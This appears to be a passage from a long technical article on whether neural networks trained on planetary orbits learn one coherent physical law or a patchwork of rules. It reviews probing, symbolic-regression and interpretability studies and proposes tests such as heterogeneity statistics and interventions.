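With 10,000 tokens, the formula gives an R² of 0.99 for 128 bins and 0.87 for 1,024 bins. But it can't explain the released network, because it predicts a practically perfect map for 7,000 bins and 20 billion tokens. Liu and colleagues found that gains slowed markedly in larger runs, but they tested only up to 100 million tokens.

Their simplest remedy was to give the network continuous coordinates instead of bins. They also found a likely reason this had worked less well than bins for Vafa and colleagues. When a network continues an orbit from its own predictions, each small error feeds into the next prediction. Bins limit this buildup of error by rounding each prediction to a point on a fixed grid. With continuous coordinates, the predicted planet often fell into the star or flew away.

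Liu and colleagues corrected this with the second change, which added random errors to the past positions during training but kept the correct next position as the target. The network therefore learned to recover from slightly wrong inputs. With the best noise level, continuous coordinates beat bins for every amount of training data. Without noise, continuous coordinates could do worse than bins when the training set was large, as it was for Vafa and colleagues.

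### A long history or a short one

The third change was to limit how many past positions the network receives. Liu and colleagues call this number the context length, which is unrelated to contexts in the sense of different solar systems. Their simulated planets had semi-major axes from 0.5 to 2 and eccentricities up to 0.8. Each sequence had 100 positions, 0.2 time units apart, which covers between one and nine orbits. The whole history therefore covers the complete ellipse, while two positions cover only a short piece of it.

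Liu and colleagues then used linear probes to look for two sets of quantities. One consisted of the size of the force and its x and y components. The other described the ellipse. It contained half the longest diameter, half the shortest diameter, and the Laplace–Runge–Lenz vector, which points from the star toward the planet's closest approach. When GM is 1, the components of this vector are e₁ and e₂ in the formula above. These are approximate R² values for the best layer of each network:

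| Quantities | 100 past positions | 2 past positions |
|---|---|---|
| Ellipse | 0.998 | 0.9 |
| Force | 0.9 | 0.999 |

Between these extremes the change was gradual. (A caption in the appendix reverses the direction, apparently by mistake.) The network also predicted better with the long history, which makes sense if it fits an ellipse. An error in either of two positions directly affects the planet's estimated velocity, but fitting a curve to a hundred positions averages out much of the error.

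In the version of the paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Liu and colleagues describe the long-history network as "fitting elliptical parameters instead of computing gravitational forces". The probes are better evidence that the network fits elliptical parameters than that it doesn't compute forces, and even a near-perfect probe score doesn't show that the network uses the probed quantity.

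The same caution applies to the short-history network, which can't simply be using the step formula from the Feynman example. The most elongated of the small orbits brings the planet to within 0.1 of the star, where the acceleration is 100. With a time step of 0.2, the formula would move the planet 4 units there, although the whole orbit is only 1 unit long. The network may well use the force, but it must combine it with something more elaborate.

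We also can't assume that the original orbit transformer fits ellipses, because Liu and colleagues probed it only for coordinates. It's a reasonable guess, though, because the observations in half of its training sequences were six months apart. A planet 0.3 AU from a star like the Sun goes around three times in that time, so calculating the force at the last known position and taking one step would be useless for predicting its next position.

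### Only one star

All the orbits in this experiment have GM = 1, so the rule had to work for many starting positions and velocities but only one star. A network could pass the test with the rule 1/r², which does not include the star's mass.

Two past positions are enough only because of this restriction. They give the planet's position and velocity, but calculating how strongly the star pulls requires a third position. In the Feynman example, the three x coordinates give an acceleration of (0.423 − 2 × 0.480 + 0.500)/0.01 = −3.7 at the middle position. An inverse-square law gives −3.68 there if GM is 1, so GM is about 1. If the stars had different masses, a network limited to two positions could not predict orbits accurately, whichever law it had learned.

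A later paper, *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (Christou, Kar and colleagues, 2026), did vary the star's mass across the orbits used to train its transformers, again with bins. The networks were fine-tuned on 25 known forces per orbit, then tested with the star's mass doubled and no further training. They were scored by the average cosine of the angle between the predicted and true forces, which is 1 when every direction is right. Doubling the mass lowered a plain network's score from 0.34 to 0.27 and the best variant's from 0.54 to 0.41. That variant received positions relative to the star, and its training included an extra objective about how its activations change from step to step.

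These scores are modest, and the best variant's scores come from a single training run. The test also doesn't address the most important question about the star's mass, which is whether the predicted size of the force grows in proportion to it. Christou and colleagues point out that they still need to test this, because the direction of the force at a given position doesn't depend on mass.

### What does a score of 0.9 mean?

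Liu and colleagues conclude from an R² of 0.9 for force that the long-history network lacks Newton's law. *The Observer Effect in World Models* reports a correlation of 0.91 between a probe's output and the true force, and concludes that the network had the law. Squaring the correlation to compare it with R² gives about 0.83, so the network judged to have the law scored lower than the one judged to lack it. Its true R² may be lower still, because a correlation ignores errors in overall scale.

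The measurements differ in several ways:

- **The orbits.** Liu and colleagues used the same star throughout, while the *Observer Effect* team tested its probe outside the training range, which is harder.
- **The network.** Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates, and the other team used a much larger transformer trained to reproduce the experiment of Vafa and colleagues.
- **The comparison.** A score of 0.9 looks poor beside the 0.999 of the short-history network. A correlation of 0.91 looks excellent beside the 0.05 of the fine-tuned network.

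Both teams also reported results from their best layer. *Observer Effect* chose its layer by comparing all layers on the same 50 test sets it used for the final score, which makes the score somewhat too favourable.

*Observer Effect* presents the two results as complementary, with ordinary training producing an approximate version of the physics and the changes made by Liu and colleagues making it exact. This may be right, but a score near 0.9 doesn't require even an approximate inverse-square law. For circular orbits around one star, with radii spread evenly between 0.5 and 2, a weighted sum of the planet's coordinates and its direction from the star reproduces the force components with an R² of 0.89. Neither quantity involves an inverse square, and a network that fits ellipses could easily contain both.

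### By-products in a simpler system

Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024) had already faced this problem in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, which studied small transformers that predicted the motion of a weight on a spring. The input was a series of positions and velocities, and the spring's stiffness and the time step varied from series to series. The networks also predicted well for springs outside the training range, which is better evidence of one rule with a changing constant than orbits around a single star can provide.

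To find out which rule it was, the researchers compared three standard numerical methods:

- A *linear multistep* method combines the values and rates of change from several earlier moments.
- A *Taylor expansion* starts from the latest moment and adds corrections in rising powers of the time step.
- The *matrix exponential* turns the latest position and velocity into the next ones exactly, with four multipliers that depend on the spring and the time step.

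For a spring of frequency ω and a time step t, the matrix exponential gives

next x = x cos(ωt) + (v/ω) sin(ωt)
next v = v cos(ωt) − ωx sin(ωt)

Suppose ω is 1 and the weight starts at rest at x = 1. After one time unit the exact position is 0.54, and a Taylor expansion up to the third power gives 0.50. After three time units the exact position is −0.99, but the same expansion gives −3.5. The training data included steps as long as a full swing, so a network that relied on this expansion would often have been badly wrong.

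Each method has characteristic intermediate numbers, such as the four multipliers of the matrix exponential. Kantamneni and colleagues looked for these numbers in 25 networks and scored each method on four criteria:

| Criterion | Linear multistep | Taylor expansion | Matrix exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well a probe recovers the numbers | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| How closely this tracks the network's accuracy | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
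| How much of the activations the numbers explain | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Share of networks that still beat guessing after a replacement | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.72 |

For the last criterion, the researchers replaced a network's activations with ones calculated only from a method's intermediate numbers. When the method was the matrix exponential, 18 of the 25 networks still predicted better than guessing. When the researchers calculated the replacement for a different time step or spring, the predictions changed accordingly.

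Probes found all three sets of numbers fairly well, even though the researchers think the networks used only the matrix exponential. When they built artificial activations from the matrix exponential alone, probes for the other two methods scored about as well as they had on the real networks, so those scores could be by-products of the matrix exponential. The force in the long-history orbit network and the ellipse parameters in the short-history one could be by-products in the same way.

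Another rule besides the matrix exponential gives the exact answer. It calculates the next position from the last two, as next x = 2x cos(ωt) − previous x, and it also uses the number cos(ωt). Kantamneni and colleagues say they can't rule out that the network uses other methods alongside the matrix exponential. When they added friction to the spring, all the scores fell sharply, and the share of the activations that the matrix exponential explained dropped from 0.78 to 0.16, so they advise caution about how far the finding extends.

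### Is fitting ellipses a law?

Kepler's method of fitting ellipses meets the definition of a coherent law. One formula covers every closed orbit of a planet around a star, and its constants change in value between orbits but not in meaning. In a plane, Kepler's method and Newton's both need five numbers. Newton's uses two for the position, two for the velocity and one for GM. Kepler's uses the semi-major axis, the eccentricity, the direction of the ellipse, the planet's place on it at one moment, and GM. We can convert either set into the other.

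Newton's method is easier to extend than Kepler's when something else acts on the planet. If a second star approaches, Newton's method needs one more term of the same form, GM/r². Kepler's method can't account for the star, because the path is no longer an ellipse. Similarly, if gravity were proportional to distance to the power −2.1, Newton's method would need only a new exponent. Someone fitting a fixed ellipse would find that the planet kept leaving it, and would have to add a separate rule for how the ellipse turns.

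Ellipse-fitting is therefore a single consistent law, though it holds in fewer cases than Newton's. It holds for every solar system that Vafa and colleagues simulated, because the planets didn't pull on one another and so every orbit was an exact ellipse. Nothing in the training data could have favoured Newton's method over Kepler's.

In the first version of their paper, Liu and colleagues write that a curve-fitting network is "effectively memorizing the training distribution". This is hard to reconcile with their own result, because a network that had memorised individual orbits would not need to calculate the axes of new ones. The conference version more fairly describes ellipse-fitting as a different strategy that predicts well without reflecting the physical mechanism. In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, a blog post about the paper, Liu defends such strategies. He argues that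 people can predict the flight of a ball without solving Newton's equations, probably by extending a parabola, and that this is just as accurate and much more efficient.

Liu and colleagues also speculate that only a network with the underlying mechanism could handle situations far outside its training data. This is plausible for a third body or a new force, for the reasons above, but not for a star of 20 solar masses, because planets around such a star also move on ellipses.

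Ellipse-fitting might also explain the poor results on the inductive bias probe, which checks whether a network extrapolates from the planet's current position and velocity. The shape of the ellipse is constant throughout an orbit, so a network that extrapolated from it would give similar answers for two distant points on that orbit. Vafa and colleagues did find similar predictions for very different states. Researchers could test this explanation by repeating the probe with invented quantities that depend only on the ellipse.

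### Positions grouped by what can happen next

Vafa and colleagues propose another consistent rule for two systems that involve no physics. The first is a line of five positions. Each sequence starts at position 1 and lists moves left, moves right and pauses. Moving left from position 1 or right from position 5 is illegal. The second is the board game Othello, where each sequence lists the squares where the players put their pieces. The researchers trained several kinds of network to predict the next move in these sequences.

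On the line, positions 2, 3 and 4 all allow the same three moves. A network that only has to predict which moves are allowed next can therefore sort the five positions into three groups, the left end, the middle and the right end. In Othello, many different boards also allow the same set of moves. Vafa and colleagues suspected that networks carry this grouping over to new tasks.

They tested this with a simpler form of the inductive bias probe. They gave every position a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tuned a network on 100 labelled examples, and recorded its labels for new sequences. They did this 100 times with different labels. If the network works with the true positions, its labels for two different positions should be unrelated. The score is 1 in that case and 0 if the network always gives both positions the same label. The table shows the scores separately for pairs that allow the same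 moves and pairs that don't:

| Network | Line, same moves | Line, different moves | Othello, same moves | Othello, different moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.740 | 0.844 | 0.521 | 0.798 |
| LSTM | 0.873 | 0.952 | 0.519 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.626 | 0.710 | 0.458 | 0.625 |
| Mamba | 0.764 | 0.933 | 0.485 | 0.729 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.778 | 0.920 | 0.553 | 0.694 |

Every network, including the four that process a sequence one item at a time, was worse at telling two Othello positions apart when both allowed the same moves. In another experiment, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned networks to output the whole board. The predicted board was often wrong, but it frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the true one.

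Grouping by legal moves is one rule because the same short instruction, to find the legal moves and ignore everything else, applies to every position. It resembles a translation into new variables, except that several states share one value, so nobody can recover the state from the value. A network that used this rule would confuse positions 2, 3 and 4 with one another on every new task, but never position 1 with position 5. It would make the same mistakes even if it worked out the legal moves with a collection of narrow rules, as some research suggests Othello networks do. The mistakes of a patchwork would have no such common pattern.

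The evidence suggests that the transformer tends toward this rule but does not fully follow it. A network that fully followed the rule would score 0 on pairs with the same moves, but the transformer scored 0.626 on the line. Such a network would also give the same label to any two sequences that end at the same position, which would earn a score of 1 on a similar scale. The transformer scored 0.483.

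The pattern on the line could also have a simpler explanation, which is that the network merely confuses nearby positions. Positions that allow the same moves are on average 1.3 steps apart, compared with 2.3 steps for positions that allow different moves. The board experiment also needs a check, because a few wrong squares may often leave the legal moves unchanged. Researchers could change the same number of squares at random and measure how often the legal moves stay the same.

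The trained networks must also have kept more precise information about position than the three groups provide. After a right move from somewhere in the middle, a second right move is legal if the player started at position 2 or 3 but not at position 4, and the networks almost always chose legal moves. The grouping describes which differences in position affect their answers on a new task.

A network trained to predict the positions of orbiting planets could group them in a similar way, because it can make the same predictions for two light planets that follow the same path but differ in mass.

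## Tests that change the system on purpose

A network that fits ellipses uses one rule, and so does a network that applies Newton's law, so a test for a patchwork should pass both. Researchers can deliberately change the solar system and check whether the network's rule stays the same, whatever that rule is. The five samples in the orbit study couldn't show whether the rule stays the same because each was a random mixture of systems.

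### Comparing groups of systems

The test has five steps:

1. Sort the systems into groups by a physical property, such as the star's mass, the size of the orbit or its eccentricity.
2. Read the forces out of the network in the same way for every group. If the readout involves fine-tuning, use a single fine-tuned copy, because separate copies might differ for reasons unrelated to the systems.
3. Fit the same form to the forces in each group, for example F = k/rⁿ.
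4. Repeat each fit on several random selections of whole systems from the same group. The spread of the results gives the standard error, which is the typical error in a fitted value.
5. Compare the disagreement between groups with the disagreement within them.

In this invented example, three networks each provide forces for four groups of systems, sorted by the star's mass. Every fitted exponent n has a standard error of 0.1. The second network's exponents refer to its own variable rather than ordinary distance.

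| Network | Lightest stars | Second group | Third group | Heaviest stars | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newton's law | 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| Unfamiliar but consistent law | 3.0 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 2 |
| Patchwork | 0.4 | 2.0 | 3.1 | 1.2 | 399 |

The last column is the heterogeneity statistic, which measures how much the groups disagree:

Q = sum over the groups of (exponent − average exponent)² / (standard error)²

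For the patchwork, the average exponent is 1.675 and the squared differences from it add up to 3.99. Dividing by 0.1² gives 399.

If all four groups share one exponent, Q averages 3 (the degrees of freedom, one less than the number of groups) and exceeds 7.8 only about one time in twenty. A Q of 2 is therefore consistent with a single law, while a Q of 399 practically rules out a shared exponent.

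Q is the same for the first two networks because it doesn't depend on the value of the shared exponent. The second network might have learned Newton's law in terms of a variable u = r^(2/3), since 1/r² is then 1/u³, or it might have learned a false law that it applies everywhere. To tell which, researchers would have to find the translation between the network's variable and r.

A low Q is evidence for one law only if the standard error is small. With a standard error of 1.0 instead of 0.1, the patchwork's Q would be 4.0, which a single law could easily produce. The orbit study may have had this problem, since even random samples from the same pool gave unrelated formulas. In large simulations, the standard error may be so tiny that even trivial differences give a high Q. Exponents of 2.00, 2.01, 1.99 and 2.00 with a standard error of 0.001 give a Q of 200, although for most purposes the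 network has one law. Researchers should therefore report the size of the differences along with Q.

The constant k needs a check too. If it describes the star's pull, it should double when the star's mass doubles.

Grouping the data in only one way can also hide a patchwork. Suppose a network uses one rule for planets within 5 AU of their star and another for planets farther out. If every star-mass group contains the same mix of orbits, all the groups will give the same blended exponent. Grouping by orbit size would reveal the switch.

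### When one rule looks like several

A high Q shows that the groups don't share the fitted form, but they may share another. The orbit study's experiment with two bodies of similar mass gave the formula F ∝ m₁/exp(r). If a network followed this formula exactly and we fitted a power law near 1, 2, 3 and 4 AU, the exponents would be about 1, 2, 3 and 4. With a standard error of 0.1, Q would be 500, higher than for the invented patchwork, even though one short formula covers all four groups.

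The regular rise in the exponents suggests a common rule. Researchers could test this by fitting a wider family, F = k exp(−br)/rⁿ. Every group would then give n near 0 and b near 1.

Leaving out a variable can have a similar effect. The rule F = mv²/r, where m is the planet's mass and v its speed, gives an exponent of 2 among circular orbits around one star. On an ellipse with an eccentricity of 0.5, however, the planet's farthest point is three times as far from the star as its nearest point, and the planet moves a third as fast there. The calculated force is therefore 27 times weaker at the farthest point, which means an exponent of 3. Groups with different eccentricities would give different exponents until the researchers included speed in the formula.

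A wider form, though, is convincing only if it needs few constants for each group and predicts systems that weren't used to fit it.

A network's small errors can also create differences between groups. In *Mechanisms of Misgeneralization in Physical Sequence Modeling*, Nishi, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models, which generate sequences by gradually removing noise, on sequences that varied in a known quantity, such as the energy of a double pendulum. They then measured that quantity in the generated sequences. Its distribution often differed from that in the training data, although individual sequences could look plausible.

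In one task, each number x in a sequence was followed by r times the smaller of x and 1 − x. The training sequences covered values of r from 0 to 2 evenly, but the model generated too many sequences with r between 1.1 and 1.4 and too few with r above about 1.5. For sine waves of different periods, the distribution hardly shifted. The double pendulum's energies shifted upward because small irregularities in position look like extra speed.

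Nishi and colleagues' result shows that errors can bias a fitted constant more in one group than in another, though they didn't test whether a model uses one law throughout. This could be a serious problem for orbits. Suppose a network continues an orbit in weekly steps and each coordinate is off by 0.007 AU, roughly the orbit transformer's typical error. If the errors are independent, calculating the acceleration from three successive positions gives an error of about 47 AU per year squared along each axis. The true acceleration is 39.5 for the Earth and 1.46 for Jupiter, so in groups with large orbits the measured acceleration would be almost entirely error. Since this error doesn't shrink with distance, the fitted exponent there would be close to zero, and a network that used Newton's law everywhere would look like a patchwork. Half-year steps would reduce the error to 0.07, which is small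 enough for Jupiter, but they would be too long for the inner planets.

Nishi and colleagues predicted many of the shifts by adding errors like the model's to real sequences and remeasuring the quantity. As a control, researchers could likewise add the network's typical errors to true orbits in each group and repeat the fits. The resulting Q would show how much disagreement to expect from errors alone.

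### One formula for many systems

Researchers can use symbolic regression to search for one formula that fits many datasets, with some constants free to differ between them, instead of choosing the formula's form in advance. Tenachi, Ibata and colleagues (2023) built such a search in *Class Symbolic Regression*. A neural network generates formulas, and the program adjusts each formula's constants to fit all the datasets. Training rewards the network for formulas that fit well overall.

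The formulas can contain constants shared by all datasets and constants specific to each one. For falling objects, the height after a time t depends on the acceleration of gravity, which is the same for every object, and on the starting height and speed, which vary between objects. The search fits one value of the acceleration to all datasets and a separate starting height and speed to each. In the notation of a coherent law, the shared constant belongs to the form g, and the separate ones are the context constants θ.

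Tenachi and colleagues also tried the method on a problem close to the orbit study. They simulated 29 streams of stars moving through a galaxy, each following roughly one orbit. The stars in a stream obey

½v² = E − Φ

where v is the speed, E is the stream's energy per unit mass, and Φ depends on the galaxy's gravity at the star's position. E differs from stream to stream, but all the streams share the same Φ. With 1% noise in the data, none of the 16 searches that used a single stream found the right formula. When the search used all 29 streams, it succeeded nearly half the time.

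Many wrong formulas fitted a single stream almost perfectly, so finding different formulas for different streams would not have been evidence of different laws. With 10% noise, the method failed even when it used all the streams, because the right formula improved R² by only about a millionth over the wrong ones.

Russeil, Olivetti de França and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-View Symbolic Regression*, fit a formula's constants to each dataset separately, then score the formula by its largest error on any dataset. A formula therefore can't make up for failing on one dataset by fitting the others very well.

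One of their tests shows the danger of narrow groups. They divided a cubic curve, with terms up to x³, into four pieces, each covering a different range of x. When the data were noisy, searches on a single piece often returned a simpler curve that was adequate for that piece but wrong elsewhere. The search that used all four pieces found the cubic in almost every setting. The two straight lines that fitted orbital speeds near 1 AU and 4 AU were likewise wrong outside those ranges.

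Judging formulas by their worst error instead of their total error can change the result. Suppose one formula has errors of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 2.0 in four groups, and another has an error of 0.7 in each. The first has the smaller total, but it fails badly in the fourth group, so the second is the better candidate for a shared law. *Exploring Multi-view Symbolic Regression methods in physical sciences* (Russeil, Olivetti de França and colleagues, 2025) compares four programs, two of which use the worst error and two the total. PySR, the program used in the orbit study, can now search for shared formulas, but it uses the total, so anyone who repeats the study with it should check the error in every group.

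The comparison also includes 1933 measurements of friction in pipes of increasing roughness. The programs treated each pipe as a separate dataset with its own constants, but Russeil and colleagues point out that the roughness should ideally appear in the equation. The star's mass has the same role in the orbit study. If a search gives each group of stars its own constant, the next step is to check whether these constants vary with the stars' masses.

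A search for a shared formula will return one even if the network uses a patchwork of rules, so researchers should compare its fit with that of the best separate formula for each group. If the shared formula fits every group about as well as that group's own formula does, one law is the better explanation. The evidence favours a patchwork if repeated searches within each group keep returning the same accurate formula, while no short shared formula fits nearly as well. If neither search gives stable results, as happened with the orbit transformer, the test is inconclusive.

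### Invariance across environments

Statisticians have used a related idea to look for causes. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) starts from the observation that a prediction based on causes should keep working when something else about the situation changes, while one based only on correlation may fail.

Their method needs data from several environments, such as an undisturbed system and the same system after an intervention. For every possible set of predictors, it tests whether one equation with those predictors works equally well in all environments. It counts as causes only the variables that belong to every set that passes. If the assumptions hold, the chance of including a variable that isn't a cause stays below a level the researchers choose, such as 5%.

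Suppose we want to know which of three quantities determine a planet's acceleration: the star's mass M, the distance r or the planet's speed v. If all the orbits are circular, three pairs of quantities predict it perfectly:

- M and r, through GM/r²
- v and r, through v²/r
- M and v, through v⁴/(GM)

All three formulas work for a star of any mass, so changing only the mass can't distinguish them. Since no quantity appears in all three pairs, the method identifies no causes. Adding environments with elongated orbits makes the second and third formulas fail. Only sets that contain both M and r still pass, so the method identifies those two as causes. This is why the groups in a test for one law should differ in more than one property.

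The method depends on several assumptions:

- The interventions may change the predictors, but not the equation that produces the target or the distribution of its errors.
- The errors are independent of the target's causes. A hidden factor that influences both can violate this.
- The equation has the assumed form. The basic version is linear, although taking logarithms makes products and powers linear too.

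The environments must also differ enough to rule out the wrong sets. Otherwise, the method may miss real causes, as it did with the circular orbits.

If the target is the force that a network outputs, the first assumption is partly safe, because the network's weights stay the same in every system. But fixed weights also make the output one fixed function of the whole input, even if that function is a patchwork, so invariance is informative only when a few physical quantities and a simple equation are enough. The assumption about errors is harder to defend. A network may well be less accurate for unusual systems, so a set could fail the test even though the network used the same rule throughout.

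### Laws learned from the real solar system

Two earlier studies recovered inverse-square gravity from records of the real solar system, but they differed in how much of the law's unity the researchers had built in. *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues, 2022) used the motions of 31 bodies over 30 years, including the Sun, the planets and the larger moons. Its graph network has a node for each body and a link for each of the 465 pairs. A single function computes the force between every pair from their distance and direction and one adjustable number for each body.

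The researchers built two of Newton's laws into the network. The network calculates a body's acceleration by dividing the total force on it by the body's adjustable number, as in F = ma, so this number acts as a mass. The network also makes the forces between two bodies equal and opposite, as Newton's third law requires. It still had to learn how the force depends on distance and mass.

Symbolic regression on the learned forces returned Newton's formula, in which force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance. The average error in the masses was about 9.1%, and it fell to 1.6% when the researchers replaced the learned function with the formula and fitted the masses again. The masses of bodies that barely affect any others were the least accurate, for much the same reason that the orbit transformer couldn't learn the masses of light planets.

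Lemos and colleagues built part of the unity into their network by giving all pairs of bodies one function and each body one adjustable constant, which is already close to the form of a coherent law. The function could still have used the constants as labels and applied a separate rule to each pair. The good fit of Newton's short formula is evidence that it didn't. The result shows that a network can learn one force law when its design favours one, but it is little evidence of whether a transformer would do so without that help.

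Zhong, Miller and Maggioni (2021), in *Machine Learning for Discovering Effective Interaction Kernels between Celestial Bodies from Ephemerides*, imposed much less. They fitted their model to the first 450 years of a 500-year record of daily positions for the Sun, the eight planets and the Moon. In the model, each body's pull on each other body has its own curve, called an interaction kernel, which makes 90 curves for ten bodies. Each curve has 94 adjustable numbers, and no two curves have to be alike, so the model could have become a patchwork with a different law for every pair.

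The nine curves for the Sun's pull matched Newton's law to within about one part in 100,000. This agreement is stronger evidence of a single law than a shared function would have been, because the design didn't require the curves to agree. The planets' much weaker pulls on one another gave less regular curves, probably because numerical errors were large in comparison.

Zhong and colleagues assumed a common form only afterwards, to estimate the masses. They wrote each curve as a constant for the pulling body times a shared function of distance, and among functions of the form 1/r^p, p = 3 fitted best. This corresponds to inverse-square gravity because the model multiplies the curve by the separation between the bodies, which contributes a factor of r. A separate exponent for each pair would have allowed a direct comparison between groups, but they don't report one.

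The separate curves also predicted the shift in Mercury's orbit more accurately than Newton's law did. In the data, Mercury's closest point to the Sun moves by about 577 arcseconds per century. The learned model gave 567, but Newton's law gave only 533 because it leaves out the effects of relativity. The flexible curves had fitted part of those effects, so a set of separate rules can predict better than a single law that is slightly wrong.

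Both studies took their data from tables rather than raw observations. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory calculates these tables with equations of motion and adjusts them to match observations. The data therefore came from one set of equations, much as in the simulated orbits.

### Separate theories that turn out to be one

A program can also learn separate rules first and look for a common form later. Wu and Tegmark (2018), in *Toward an AI Physicist for Unsupervised Learning*, tested this on simulated worlds in which a ball moves through regions with different forces, such as uniform gravity, a spring force or a magnetic field. Each world has several laws, so a single rule for everything would be a mistake.

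Their program trains several small networks at once, each with a second part that predicts where its rule applies. It scores them by the harmonic mean of their errors on each example, which rewards specialization. If two networks have errors of 1 and 100, the harmonic mean is 1.98. Halving the smaller error lowers it to about 1, while halving the larger one lowers it only to 1.96. Training therefore mostly improves whichever network is already better at that example.

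The program then simplifies each learned rule, for example by replacing 0.99999994 with 1. To find rules that might belong together, it sorts them by description length. It compares the formulas in each cluster, keeps what they have in common and replaces the numbers that differ with adjustable constants. From regions with uniform forces of different strengths and directions, it obtained

next x = 2 × current x − previous x + p₁

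and the same equation for y with a constant p₂. This is the step-by-step form of Newtonian motion under a constant acceleration, and p₁ and p₂ are its context constants. The program recovered the laws in 92.5% of 40 worlds, counting a world as solved only if whole numbers and fractions came out exactly right. A standard network of similar size solved none.

Wu and Tegmark note that Newton's law of gravitation can be seen as a merger of this kind, in which the formulas for different planets become one formula with the planet's mass as a constant. Two unrelated rules can have the same description length, so the evidence for unity comes from comparing the formulas. Wu and Tegmark's program also favours specialized rules by design, so finding several at first doesn't show that several are needed.

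### Changing one planet to shift the prediction for another

The comparison of groups relies on readouts and fitted formulas, which caused much of the trouble in the orbit study. A different test needs only the network's predicted positions. It uses Myrvold's idea that a unified theory makes one fact informative about another.

The orbit transformer's sequences alternate between the planets of a system. In a system with two planets, A and B, and half-year steps, the network has two positions for each planet after two rounds, one too few to work out the star's mass. Planet A's third position supplies the missing information. If the network uses one law with one mass for the star, that position should help it predict planet B's third position.

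Researchers could change planet A's third position to where it would be if the star were twice as heavy, and change nothing else. If planet B is 5 AU from a star like the Sun, the star's pull moves it about 0.39 AU in one step from where it would have gone in a straight line. Doubling the star's mass should therefore shift the prediction for planet B by another 0.39 AU toward the star, or about 28 of the network's bins. A network that handles each planet with a separate rule wouldn't shift its prediction for planet B.

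A network that fits ellipses would also pass this test if it used the same value of GM for both planets. It should pass, because the test is for one law. The shift might be smaller than 0.39 AU if the network relied partly on the typical mass of a star in its training data. Researchers could repeat the test with planet B at other distances and around other stars. Under Newton's law, the shift should be a quarter as large at 10 AU as at 5 AU, while a patchwork could produce a shift at some distances and none at others.

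## Is the same computation at work in every case?

Besides moving planet A and watching the prediction for planet B, researchers can look at the activations inside the network. A network with a coherent law should use the same computation for every solar system, with different constants as inputs. In a network with a patchwork of rules, we'd expect different parts to produce the predictions for different systems.

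### Copying a quantity between systems

An *intervention* changes a network's activations partway through its calculation, then lets the network finish as usual. Suppose a combination of activations in the orbit transformer seems to represent GM. Researchers could run the network on a system whose star has one solar mass and on another whose star has two, then copy that combination's value from the second run into the first. If the network uses one law, its predictions for the first system should shift by as much as in the test with planets A and B, about 0.39 AU for a planet 5 AU from the star.

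The copied value comes from a different solar system, so shifts of the right size would be good evidence that the network represents GM the same way in both systems and uses it in the same calculation. In a patchwork, the parts used for the first system might not respond to the copied value, or might respond too much or too little.

An *ablation* removes part of a network's computation, for example by setting a group of activations to zero. Removing part of a shared law should spoil the predictions for every system, while removing one narrow rule should spoil them only for the systems that the rule covers.

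Both tests depend on finding the right activations. The map from activations to GM has to be simple and the same for every system, because an unrestricted map can make almost any algorithm pass. A negative result is also ambiguous, since the network may have a second copy of whatever the researchers changed or removed.

### Addition on a circle

Researchers have used these methods most thoroughly on modular addition, which is addition on a clock face. With 7 numbers on the dial, 3 + 6 gives 2, the remainder when 9 is divided by 7. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 rounds of training, its accuracy on the remaining pairs rose to nearly 100%.

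The researchers concluded that the network had learned to add with trigonometry. To add a and b modulo P, it does the following:

1. It turns each number into an angle, 2πka/P and 2πkb/P, and represents each angle by its sine and cosine. The whole number k is called the frequency.
2. It combines these into the sine and cosine of the summed angle, using identities such as cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B.
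3. It gives each possible answer c the score cos(2πk(a + b − c)/P), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.
4. It repeats this for several frequencies and adds up the scores.

For 3 + 6 modulo 7, the score is cos(2πk(9 − c)/7). At c = 2 the angle is a whole number of turns, so the score is 1 for every k:

| Frequency | c = 0 | c = 1 | c = 2 | c = 3 | c = 4 | c = 5 | c = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
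| k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| k = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| k = 3 | 0.62 | −0.90 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Total | −0.5 | −0.5 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The network used five frequencies, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. One would be enough if the arithmetic were perfect, but modulo 113 the best wrong answer would score 0.998 against 1 for the right one, so a tiny error could change the result. Adding frequencies widens the gap between the two scores.

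Someone who expected ordinary addition followed by division would find only sines and cosines, which would look as odd as the formulas from the orbit transformer. But here one short formula gives the right answer for every pair. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores.

Ablations supported this account. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores greatly increased the network's error, while removing everything except the five reduced it by 70%. Nanda and colleagues also removed the ten combinations of neuron activations that carry the sines and cosines of the five frequencies. The error rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

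*Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) lists seven earlier studies of modular addition in which other networks also arranged the numbers on a circle.

### The clock and the pizza

Networks that place numbers on a circle may still combine them differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared two small transformers that add modulo 59. They concluded that the first, a standard transformer, adds the two numbers' angles, as the method above requires, and they call this the clock algorithm. The second had a simplified form of attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different places in the input. They concluded that it takes the midpoint between the two numbers' points on the circle. The midpoint lies inside the circle, and its direction from the centre shows which "pizza slice" it is in, which gives the answer.

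The pizza algorithm has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a twelve-hour dial, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, and so are 2 and 8. Both midpoints fall at the centre, although the sums are 8 and 10. More generally, the score for each answer is the clock score multiplied by

|cos(πk(a − b)/P)|

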